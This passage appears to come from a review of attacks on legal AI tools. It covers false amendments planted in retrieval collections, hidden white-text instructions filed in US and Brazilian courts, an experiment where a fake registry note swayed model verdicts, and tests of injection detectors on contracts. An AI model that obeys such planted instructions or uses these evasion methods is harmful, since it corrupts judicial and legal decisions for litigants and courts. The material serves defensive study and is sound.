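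A rule that uses only the wording of the passages must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Counting the four older texts as one source would help a little, since they all repeat the same act. The vote would then be tied, which removes the old law's advantage but does not show whether the amendment is real. Checking that requires a source outside the passages, and the official register works only if it is up to date.

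A provenance filter, which accepts or rejects documents by their origin, also depends on an up-to-date list. To measure the effect of an outdated list, He took a genuine 2026 amendment on fire safety and wrote 20 questions whose answers depend on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment in the collection, and 16 with the amendment on the approved list. When the amendment was in the collection but missing from the list, the filter treated it as suspect, but the system still answered 17 correctly.

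This result does not show that provenance filtering is harmless when the list is out of date, because the amendment got through the same gap as the planted text. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but their wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions in 14 of the 16 questions where it was distinctive enough to trace. If an operator closed that gap, the system would presumably get few more of these questions right than the 3 it got right without the amendment.

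Different versions of the same document also caused errors, even without an attacker. He tested the system with twelve questions about editions and dates on two larger collections that included amended documents. On each collection, the system answered one of the five relevant questions by presenting a rule not yet in force as current. It also failed to attribute the rule to the right document in both questions that tested this. He asked too few questions to estimate an error rate, but the results show that approving every document does not ensure that the system applies the right version.

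For these reasons, He recommends that operators authenticate and log every new document, including official amendments, before indexing it, and require answers to state the document, edition and commencement date they rely on. Updating the list then becomes a legal task as well as a technical one, because someone has to add each amendment promptly and keep the superseded version for questions about earlier events.

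### Filters tested on general text

None of the other filtering studies discussed here used legal text. Bin Munir et al. and Wei et al. tested their defences on the same three sets of general questions, and Sung et al. searched scientific and medical documents.

Bin Munir and colleagues' defence, TRIS, applies up to three checks to retrieved passages before they reach the model. It groups the passages by meaning and keeps the largest group, removes passages whose opening repeats the question, and can use a language model to check whether each remaining passage contradicts what the model learned in training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, the first two checks reduced attack success from 67%, 87% and 64% on the three sets to 3%, 14% and 4%. Accuracy recovered to 74%, 58% and 76%, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% without an attack.

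The check for repeated questions did most of this filtering, and an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question. On one set, 99.4% of reworded passages still reached the top 50 results, and attacks succeeded 32% of the time with the first two checks in place. Adding the memory check reduced attack success to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

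Both the grouping and the memory check could work against a genuine amendment. Keeping the largest group means keeping whichever version of a rule has the most copies, unless the versions are too alike for the grouping to separate. The memory check keeps a passage that shows evidence of a legitimate update, but a fake amendment notice can supply the same kind of evidence. Bin Munir and colleagues tested the check on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it removed none of the 50 genuine passages. However, the model had no memory of those events for the passages to contradict, whereas it may have a clear memory of the old rule when a law has been amended.

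After an initial search, ShieldRAG removes passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, and has the model answer from each remaining passage separately. It then searches for evidence on each candidate answer, excluding the passages that produced those answers, and combines what it finds with the model's own knowledge. Wei and colleagues planted five documents per question, drawn from three kinds of attack. With Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 88%, 64% and 66% on the three test sets to 14%, 5% and 10%, while correct answers rose from 10%, 30% and 36% to 57%, 77% and 80%. The system took nearly five times as long as ordinary RAG.

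The attacker in the test with 65% exposure knew the word-overlap limits and rewrote the planted documents to fit within them, which raised attack success from 20% to 27%. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who also plants documents for the second search. The method also needs genuine evidence in the collection or a correct memory in the model. In one of their examples, about how many seasons a television series had, the second search found nothing useful and the right answer came from the model's memory alone. If a law was recently amended, the same process could lead the model to confidently restore the old rule.

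Word-overlap filters can also worsen the ranking of genuine documents, as Sung and colleagues found. They removed every document that contained at least 95% of a question's key terms, weighted by rarity, which eliminated planted documents that repeated the whole question. The quality score for the ranking of genuine documents fell only slightly on the scientific collection, from 0.465 to 0.440 out of 1, but halved on the medical collection, from 0.267 to 0.134. The medical queries averaged only 2.5 key terms, so a useful document could easily contain them all. Legal questions often include quotations from the relevant provision, so a similar filter might remove the provision itself.

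Attackers do not need to predict the exact question. On longer scientific questions, planted documents containing two randomly chosen key terms from the question reached the top ten results 40% of the time, and those containing four did so 90% of the time. A stricter filter kept out nearly all of the four-term documents, but it reduced the ranking score to below 0.1 on both collections.

### How the collection affects detection

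A detector that works on one collection can fail on another. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted documents about attacks such as bypassing a login in two collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of questions and answers about computer security. A detector that looks for rare words had an F1 score of 0.40 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the security collection. F1 combines the share of planted documents found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Words such as "bypass" are rare in an encyclopedia but common in discussions of security. For three of the four detectors, the scores on the two collections differed by a factor of 13 to 62. The fourth compared how often a document appeared in sensitive and in ordinary searches. It did better on both collections, scoring 0.63 on Wikipedia and 0.17 on the security collection. These are exploratory results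 from nine attacks per collection.

Thornton also recommends combining search by meaning with search by keyword. Each attack used a pair of documents. Search by meaning alone returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, while the combined search never did. But when the attacker designed the documents for both kinds of search, the combined search returned the pair in all 25 tests.

Thornton reports that these informed attacks succeeded 20% to 44% of the time against the recommended defence, combined search, counting only cases where the documents also stayed out of ordinary searches. By that stricter measure, the original attacks succeeded 6% of the time against search by meaning alone. However, Thornton tested the informed attacks on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, which probably made retrieval easier, so the comparison does not establish how much protection combined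 search gives.

Thornton leaves legal collections to future work. A false amendment would use the same vocabulary as a real one, so results on the security collection are probably a better guide to law than results on Wikipedia. Tests of a detector on a legal collection should include recent genuine amendments among the harmless documents, because a detector that flags them would keep current law from reaching the model.

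## Hidden instructions in court filings and case facts

A litigant can get text to a model without access to a legal database, because courts routinely accept documents from the parties. In 2026, courts in the United States and Brazil caught people filing documents containing text invisible to human readers and addressed to any AI that might process them. A PDF or Word file stores its characters separately from their colour and size, and most AI tools extract only the characters. White text on a white page therefore reaches the model as ordinary text.

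These are instruction injections, since the hidden text gives commands. Sadhu and colleagues have tested a similar command under controlled conditions.

### The Connecticut case

On 6 August 2026, Judge Walter Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned a self-represented plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a suit alleging privacy violations and discrimination. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the decision as apparently the first in the United States to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

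The plaintiff had asked for a default, a ruling against a party who fails to respond, and the chief clerk had refused. On 24 July the plaintiff filed a new motion. According to the passages of the order in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the motion contained tiny white text under the heading and at the end. The text told any AI reading the motion to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. It also claimed that the default was already due under the current court rules. A model that ignored the command could still have accepted this claim about the law.

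Extra white space revealed the hidden text. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the court's explanation that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's other pleadings. Bush and Gray add that the judge noticed the extra space while reviewing the case on paper. Checking for white space on paper would not reveal text in a file's metadata or behind an image.

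*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from the order, in which the judge wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings and that the hidden instruction had no effect on any ruling. The plaintiff's misconduct was the attempt to influence an AI. After the court had warned him about concealed text, he also hid nonsense, a greeting and a link to a video in further filings.

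The plaintiff told the judge that the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe him. The plaintiff also argued to Koebler that little harm was possible, because either the court had no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI would read it and the audit would have served its purpose. He left out the possibility that a system could follow the instruction without anyone noticing. It would also have been a poor audit, because a favourable ruling could have meant either that the instruction worked or that the motion was sound.

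The judge sanctioned the plaintiff by withdrawing his right to file electronically. According to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), he must now file on paper, in person, at the clerk's office. He can continue his case and can still use AI to prepare filings if he verifies the output. Requiring paper suits the offence because white text is lost in printing.

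Connecticut already had a court rule on AI, but it requires people to check a tool's output and does not cover someone who corrupts the input. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent authority and the general duty of good faith. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side has no chance to answer.

### The Brazilian case

Three months earlier, on 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, had fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to AI in a petition for an employment claim worth about R$842,500. The instructions, in white text, told any AI to contest the petition only superficially and to leave its documents unchallenged, whatever the user asked. Sagin quotes the judgment at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The obvious target was software used by the defendant's lawyer, since it is the defendant who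 contests a petition, but the judge considered that the text could also have distorted a draft judgment.

Accounts differ on who noticed the hidden text. The court that developed Galileu, an AI tool for Brazil's labour courts, credits the tool. According to the court's notice, translated in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), Galileu detected the passage, alerted the user and kept the text from being processed, and the judge then examined it. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed anomalies in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the words. Both accounts can be true if the judge changed the colour to check the alert, which is roughly how Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026) presents it. A single success reported by the tool's developer does not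 show how much hidden text the tool misses.

There is no evidence that the instruction influenced any AI. Galileu excluded it, and the defendant never filed a defence that the instruction could have weakened.

The judge fined the lawyers jointly 10% of the value of the claim (about R$84,250, or $16,000), half the legal maximum. He also reported them to the state bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers, but he held that that rule protects legitimate advocacy and does not cover sabotaging the court. He held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not the instruction worked.

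Other Brazilian cases followed. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for prompt injection. A labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer in July after Galileu flagged a petition, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). The Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts, has also found such petitions in its files.

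These attempts were all detected. An instruction that worked would probably produce an ordinary-looking summary or draft, so the method's success rate cannot be estimated from the known cases.

### Official guidance to judges

England and Wales had warned judges about hidden text before either decision. The judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) defined "white text" and listed it with deepfakes as a kind of fake material that judges must know about. The guidance makes judges personally responsible and requires them always to read the underlying documents. Reading on screen will not reveal white text, but it lets a judge notice that an AI summary has left out half of the argument.

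Brazilian guidance is more detailed. A week before the Parauapebas judgment, the judiciary of Minas Gerais published CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It distinguishes hidden instructions, which are deliberate, from invented citations, which usually result from carelessness. Under the guidance, judges should use AI only for limited tasks such as summarising, and never to weigh evidence or decide the merits. They should also ask the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt before imposing one type of fine.

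CIJMG also offers judges a defensive prompt that partly conflicts with this advice. The prompt tells the AI tool to ignore and report any instructions from the parties, but also to draft a chapter imposing the maximum fine on whoever inserted them. A false alarm would then reach the judge as a drafted penalty before anyone had asked the party for an explanation. Galileu's alert in Parauapebas, by contrast, gave the technical facts and proposed no sanction. In July, Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) extended the Minas Gerais guidance to a second state.

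The most useful guidance comes from a technical note of 9 June by the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts (CNJ, 2026). It advises courts to treat every filed document as untrusted data. If a system finds hidden text, the court should keep the text out of the model's main input but preserve it and record the discovery in the case file, where the parties can see it. The judge still decides on any sanction.

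CNJ does not consider human review sufficient. Reviewers with heavy caseloads may approve outputs as a formality, and a summary shaped by a hidden instruction can still look impartial. CNJ therefore recommends that courts keep the source document, the model version, the settings and a log of inputs and outputs, so that technical staff can repeat the process later. They could then compare the outputs with and without the hidden text.

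### Changing the legal authority

Sadhu and colleagues made that comparison with human-rights cases, as part of a wider study of whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. They asked models to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on, and then give a verdict. The researchers then changed the authority in the question while keeping the facts the same.

In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. From these facts, a model would be expected to find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, but not of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

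These tests used four collections, generally with 30 cases per model. The seven open models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, though not every model was included in every test.

| Cases | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31% to 59% |
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 6 (fair trial) to Article 14 (discrimination) | 46% to 66% |
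| US Supreme Court | Subject area: criminal procedure to economic activity | 30% to 77% |
| US Supreme Court | Subject area: First Amendment to civil rights | 33% to 57% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | One contractual obligation to another | 43% to 50% |
| CaseHOLD (US court holdings) | Name of the cited precedent to a placeholder | 0% to 22% |

The models named the authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. Their conclusion is fair, because the prompt required the models to name an authority, and repeating the one in the question counted.

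The rates of change are harder to interpret. With a new article, the model must answer a new question, but the correct answer to both questions may be that there was no violation, in which case a model that keeps its verdict is right. The precedent test has a similar problem because the models still had the rest of the excerpt and all five possible holdings, so a lawyer might also choose the same holding without the case name. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

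The clearest evidence comes from cases in which the European Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so the verdict should always change when the question names the other article. The verdict changed in only 21% to 53% of these cases, while random guessing would have changed it in half. Llama-3-8B, at 21%, was clearly below that rate, which suggests that it usually reached the same verdict from the facts whichever article the question named.

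As a control, the researchers replaced the second article with a made-up authority. This changed 10% to 52% of verdicts in the human-rights cases. Both Qwen3 models changed their verdicts more often for the made-up authority than for the real Article 3. But some of those changes may be reasonable, since nobody can violate a provision that does not exist.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find when each model settled on its verdict. After every sentence of reasoning, they read the verdict the model was leaning towards from its internal state, and looked for the sentence after which this verdict no longer changed. In the Article 8 cases, the models named the article again at or after that point in 20% to 70% of answers, though a model can keep using an article without repeating its name. None settled before first naming the article. But the models usually named it in their opening sentence,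 and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence, so the method could hardly have found anything else.

The researchers compared Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, with a public base model on the same 30 cases. They rebuilt Legal-Δ-14B by adding its published weight changes to that base model, which may not be the one its developers used. The legally trained model was more accurate (83% versus 73%) but changed more of its verdicts (33% versus 27%). These are differences of three cases and two cases, too few to establish an effect of legal training. The researchers did not test either model with the planted instruction.

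### The false registry note

For that test, Sadhu and colleagues returned to the Article 8 question and added a paragraph to the end of the case facts. They presented it as a note from the court's registry, with an instruction to find a violation whatever the facts showed. They tested five models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 cases each, half of which were real violations.

Models could read the text in the experiment, as they could in the two court cases, because white lettering hides a command only from people. The experiment therefore assumes that a court's own checks have failed and the command has reached the model.

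The models gave the verdict requested in the note in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases (injection compliance), but their verdict differed from the one they gave without the note in only 18.5% to 41.4% (verdict change). In many of the other cases, they had already found a violation without the note, so their verdict stayed the same.

The two figures together give an estimate of how often the note succeeded when it had something to change. Let C be compliance and V be verdict change. If every change went the attacker's way and both rates cover the same cases, then C − V is the share of verdicts that already matched the instruction. The rest were open to change, and the share of those that did change is

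V ÷ (1 − C + V)

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, found a violation in 27 of 30 cases with the note, including 9 where it had found none without it. It had therefore found a violation in 18 cases without the note, and 9 of the other 12 verdicts (75%) changed when the note was added.

| Model | Compliance | Verdict change | Already matched (estimate) | Open verdicts that changed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
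| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 41.4% | 45% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 27.6% | 46% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.4% | 18.5% | 78% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.7% | 20.0% | 67% | 60% |

The estimates run from 51% to 84%, so the note was much more effective than the verdict-change figures suggest. Llama-3-8B had both the highest compliance and the lowest verdict change because it already found a violation in almost four-fifths of cases without the note. Only half of the cases were violations, and its accuracy of 48% was no better than guessing.

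Neither assumption is exactly true, but the errors are small. Judging by the published percentages, the rates for two models cover slightly different numbers of cases, presumably because some outputs had no usable verdict. This puts the estimate for Qwen3-14B between 50% and 53%. The estimate for Llama-3-8B is either 83% or 100%, because it is based on only five or six open verdicts. If a few verdicts changed in the opposite direction, most of the estimates would rise slightly.

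The small number of open verdicts is a more serious limitation. Qwen3-8B had about 16 and Gemma-3-12B had 10, of which 6 changed. That result is compatible with a true rate of change from about 26% to 88%, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models. Across all five models, about 40 of roughly 60 open verdicts changed, but the results are not independent because the models judged the same cases.

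Some of those verdicts might have changed even without the note. Across the five models, the rewording control changed 24 verdicts, compared with 40 for the note. The paper does not give the direction of those 24 changes, so readers can't tell how many matched the change the note was meant to cause.

The results also do not show how a court's own system would respond. The models tested are fairly small open models, whereas Sagin describes a tool in the courts of Mato Grosso that can run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden instructions and others did not. A court would have to test its own system, including the software that extracts text from filings.

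### Whether models follow the note more than the law

Sadhu and colleagues emphasise that every model complied with the note more often than it changed its verdict when the article was swapped. They infer that each model is more likely to follow a fabricated instruction than to adjust its verdict to the article in question.

The two figures do not support this inference, because compliance includes verdicts that already matched the note, while the swap figure counts only verdicts that changed. A model that always found a violation would score 100% on compliance and 0% on the swap without using either the note or the article.

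Sadhu and colleagues also report the stricter comparison, in the first two columns of figures below, which both count changed verdicts. By that measure, the note had the larger effect on only one model, Qwen3-8B. They still base their main claim on compliance, which they call the weaker and more defensible reading. It is defensible as a description of what the models produced, but it provides little evidence of what the note caused.

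| Model | Changed by the note, all cases | Changed by the article swap, all cases | Changed by the note, open verdicts (estimate) | Changed by the article swap, only one article violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 33% | 75% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28% | 31% | 51% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 59% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 19% | 41% | 84% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 20% | 37% | 60% | 43% |

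The stricter comparison is unfair in the other direction because the note could change only verdicts of no violation, while the swap could change any verdict. The last two columns partly correct for this by limiting each test to cases where a change was possible or correct. There, the note had the larger effect on four models and about the same effect on the fifth, which gives the researchers' claim some support. But the columns come from different samples, and one selects cases by the model's own verdict while the other selects them by the Court's findings. There are also too few cases to treat the result as a finding, though it justifies a better experiment.

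Such an experiment would use the same cases for both tests and add two versions of the note. One would contain an instruction to find no violation, so that a model's tendency to find violations could not be mistaken for following the instruction. The other would be a registry note of similar length with no instruction, as a neutral control.

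## Screening documents before the model reads them

In the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, the planted instruction had already reached the model. Screening software tries to catch such text before the model reads the file. Some programs look for text that a human reader would not see, and others look for wording that seems meant for a machine. Neither approach checks whether a statement is true, so screening offers only limited protection against knowledge injection.

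### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Software can look for hidden text like that in the Connecticut and Brazilian filings. It renders the page as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the result with the text that an AI tool would extract. Words that appear only in the extracted text are hidden, whatever method the author used.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool built on this principle. The tool found the hidden prompts in all 26 test files, which covered nine ways of hiding text, and in all 113 real CVs, papers and web pages that contained them. It raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 conference papers (about 0.09%). To save time, however, it runs the comparison only on passages that resemble ten phrases typical of attacks on CV screening and peer review. Murray found most of the 113 real documents by searching the web for similar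 phrases, so that test favours the tool. A hidden statement of false law would probably resemble none of the ten phrases, so the tool would not compare it with the page.

In résumés, people already hide claims more often than commands. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening, and in more than 90% of those, the hidden text listed extra skills or experience and contained no instruction.

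Zhang and colleagues also gave a vision model the page images and the full extracted text, without first searching for suspicious phrases. An estimated 92.7% of the résumés it flagged did contain manipulation. They then tried three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained manipulation. Prompt Guard, a free detector from Meta, found 5 of the 100, and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 harmless résumés, giving it a precision of 0.9%.

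The comparison is harder for Word files, because hidden text in them is often innocent. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found hidden text in 7% of 1,000 ordinary Word documents from public archives. Some extraction software also drops text that readers can see. Two of the six programs that Li tested on Word files lost headers, footers and footnotes, where a contract or brief may state an exception.

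Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents on files that contained no instructions to the model. One file was a compliance report with a hidden false claim of a security certification, and five of the eight systems repeated the claim in all ten trials. Another was a slide with three text boxes that together read "Contractor indemnifies Client". Shifting the boxes very slightly reversed the parties in the extracted text, and three of the four chat assistants reported the reversed obligation every time. The error rate depended heavily on the software that read the file. Across all the attacks, Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80% of trials, while Claude Code, which can inspect the file's internal parts, was wrong in 24%.

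Li's checking tool compares the extracted text with a reconstruction of what the reader sees. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), but the files came from a collection for testing software, and the rate could be higher on ordinary Word files. In this mode the tool ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it would pass the reversed indemnity.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a detector that combines the extracted text with features of the PDF's internal structure, such as invisible lettering and coordinates outside the page, instead of comparing the page with the text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions, and kept 2,919 for the final test. The detector missed 2 of the 973 files with hidden instructions and flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. Nearly all of these false alarms were on harmless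 files matched to the injected ones. Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, found 25% of the injected files.

Synthetic files can make detection look easier than it is. A simple classifier that used only the text got a perfect score, but it had learned marker phrases left by the program that created the attacks. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained their own detector without one family of attacks, those that spell out messages as acrostics, it ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

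### Why a visible falsehood passes

Comparing the page image with the extracted text shows only whether a person and a machine receive the same words. If a brief openly states that a party has 30 days to appeal when the law gives 60, the image and text agree, and the check finds nothing wrong. Murray's tool passes visible prompts by design, since a paper about prompt injection has to quote some. It correctly passed all six test documents with visible prompts.

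Detectors that search for instructions also miss false claims. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) discuss investigators who use language models to read material from a suspect's devices. They point out that current defences assume an attack will arrive as an instruction. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model an instruction and raises an alarm if the document overrides it, so a document that only makes a false claim causes no alarm. Undetected claims do not always work, though. In an experiment cited by Breitinger and colleagues, planted comments saying that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

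### Eleven guards on commercial contracts

Heimann and colleagues ran the most direct test of screening on legal text. They tested eleven freely available prompt-injection guards on 510 public contracts from CUAD, a collection of agreements filed with the US securities regulator, and on 683 private contracts from a working review system. The researchers work for Ivo, which sells AI contract review to legal teams, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Others can repeat the measurements on the public contracts, since the inserted texts are also public.

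The attacks concerned whether a contract promises measurable service levels, such as a minimum uptime. Heimann and colleagues added each of 14 passages to 60 contracts:

| Type of passage | Number | What the passages do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 9 | Tell an automated reviewer what to answer, what to leave out or which clause to cite. Two are textbook commands to disregard earlier instructions; others imitate system messages, drafting notes or contract clauses. |
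| False claim of scope or authority | 3 | State that lawyers have already settled the question, or that the relevant terms are in another document and outside the review. |
| Harmless control | 2 | An ordinary clause about notices, and a request that any AI reviewer include the contract's effective date. |

The guards read a contract in pieces of about 510 tokens. A typical contract has 13 pieces, and a guard flags the whole contract if any piece scores above its threshold. On unaltered contracts, the false positive rates covered the entire possible range:

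| Detector | Contracts | Unaltered contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| deepset and DistilBERT | Public | 100% |
| Highest rate among the guards | Private | 92.39% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Private | 60.61% |
| ProtectAI v1 | Private | 0.59% |
| Search for five text patterns | Private | 0.29% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M version | Public | 0% |

A 0% rate is not necessarily good, since on a second review question, about confidentiality, the same version of Prompt Guard 2 also caught none of the planted instructions.

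The five-pattern search is an ordinary text search for well-known phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Heimann and colleagues wrote the patterns before testing them on any contract. The number of attacks the search caught was within two of the best guard's total, and no guard both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. The search probably caught little more than the two textbook commands, which would account for 120 of the 540 contracts with planted instructions, or 22%.

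Heimann and colleagues compared guards using paired AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. A guard's score depends heavily on the contract itself. Suppose an unaltered long contract scores 0.90 and an unaltered short order form scores 0.30. If a planted instruction raises the order form's score to 0.35, the guard has responded, but the tampered form still scores far below the harmless long contract. Paired AUC therefore compares each tampered contract only with its own original. It is the share of pairs in which the tampered version scores higher, with ties counting as half. A guard that responds at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

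Two guards had a paired AUC below 0.5. One was ProtectAI v2 at 0.369, which means that insertions lowered the score it gave a contract more often than they raised it, possibly because added text shifts the boundaries between pieces of the contract. Heimann and colleagues report 0.814 as the best guard's result, apparently leaving out deepset, which reached 0.828 but flagged all 60 contracts before any tampering. A high paired AUC is therefore useful to a buyer only if some threshold also separates tampered contracts from clean ones.

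### Why the guards fail

Some guards barely respond to the insertion. Heimann and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the contract and how much from the inserted passage. The passage explained no more than chance would for five of the eleven guards on one collection and three on the other. (The paper's text and table disagree about which collection is which.) For ProtectAI v2, the contract explained up to 97.6% of the variation. Errors from scanning and text extraction explained only about 3%.

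Other guards respond to alarming words rather than to a passage's purpose. No guard reliably detected any planted instructions except the textbook commands. The same command usually got through when it was written as a contract clause, which is unsurprising because contracts consist largely of directions about what people must and must not do.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this explanation on ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Prompt Guard 2. It varied whether an instruction was worded harmfully or harmlessly, and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The guards responded to harmful wording, and placing the instruction inside harmless text lowered the score or did not raise it. All three let through mildly worded instructions that changed the model's task, such as an order to translate its output. Across the tests, the guards gave the attacks they missed an average attack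 probability of 1% or less, so lowering the threshold slightly would catch few of them.

Long documents make detection harder. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long texts, kept the attack and the model the same but lengthened the harmless text from a paper's abstract to the full paper. With PromptLocate, a tool for finding the injected passage, attack success rose from 13% to 45%. *LongPIBench* also found that splitting the text into pieces did not solve the problem, because large pieces led most detectors to miss more attacks and small ones produced more false alarms.

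A guard's training data also affects where it works. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the outputs of tools used by AI agents and on BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. Heimann and colleagues also tested one of these detectors, PIGuard, on contracts. The table shows the share of attacks PIGuard caught with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

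| Test material | Attacks caught by PIGuard |
|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.1% |
| Customer-service records (τ-bench) | 52.7% |
| Public contracts (CUAD) | 31.3% |
| Private contracts | 4.63% |
| Tool outputs for office, travel, banking and chat tasks (AgentDojo) | 2.1% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its excellent result there is weak evidence of how it performs on other documents. The attacks also differ between rows, but a buyer could not have predicted the contract results from the BIPIA score. At its standard threshold, PIGuard gave the highest possible risk score to a message confirming a password change.

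Even a result on contracts may not carry over to another question about the same contracts. When Heimann and colleagues changed the attacks to target the confidentiality question, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

### Prompted models and the two-stage detector

Heimann and colleagues also used general-purpose language models as detectors. They gave each model a piece of the contract and asked whether it contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. The prompt's two-part test covered whom an instruction addresses and what effect it would have.

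Claude Opus 4.8, the more capable and expensive model, had a paired AUC of 1.000 on both collections. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.982 on the private contracts and 0.969 on the public ones. Haiku's main weakness was that, in 80% of contracts, it flagged the harmless request to include the effective date. Opus did not flag this request.

The two-stage version uses Haiku to screen every contract and sends only the ones it flags to Opus for a second check. Another option is to use Haiku alone and count only the flags with at least 95% confidence.

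| Result on private contracts | Haiku with 95% confidence | Haiku, then Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered contracts flagged | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Planted instructions caught | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Harmless request to AI flagged | 65.0% | 0.0% |

The two-stage version costs 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything and 0.02 cents more per contract than using Haiku alone. Heimann and colleagues calculated these costs on unaltered contracts and did not measure speed. A collection with more suspicious text would cost more to screen, because Haiku would send more of it to Opus.

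The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the harmless request appeared in only 60 contracts, and 0 out of 60 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%. Results on other material have been worse. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the frontier models and still flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless web pages. Small models are much weaker detectors. Liu tried two with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and at a 1% false positive rate they caught only 15% and 8% of the BIPIA attacks.

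### False claims of scope and authority

The three false claims were Heimann and colleagues' closest test of knowledge injection, and no guard detected any of them. A claim that lawyers have already confirmed there are no service commitments attributes a false conclusion to an authority, much like the reported opinions that Hu and colleagues added to criminal cases.

The length of the contract was not the cause. When Heimann and colleagues gave the guards each claim on its own, every guard except those that flag almost anything scored it at 0.009 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were similar on the confidentiality question, where the guards' paired AUCs for false claims ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had the highest AUC, but its score rose just as often when the added passage was harmless, so it was apparently responding to any change in the contract.

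The prompted models caught some of the false claims, although their instructions did not mention such claims. Haiku caught more than Opus, probably because the two-part test is about instructions and Opus applied it more strictly. Haiku's looser reading would also explain why it flagged so many harmless requests. In the two-stage version, Opus makes the final decision, so it will probably let through some of the false claims that Haiku catches. A firm worried about such claims should add them to the detection prompt and measure the false alarms again, since real contracts often include true statements that some terms are in another document.

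Heimann and colleagues did not test plain false statements, such as a clause that misstates a statutory notice period without mentioning any review. They regard these as a problem for verification rather than injection detection. Their results for false claims therefore do not show that a prompted model would notice a misstatement of the law.

### What a 1% false positive rate means for 1,000 contracts

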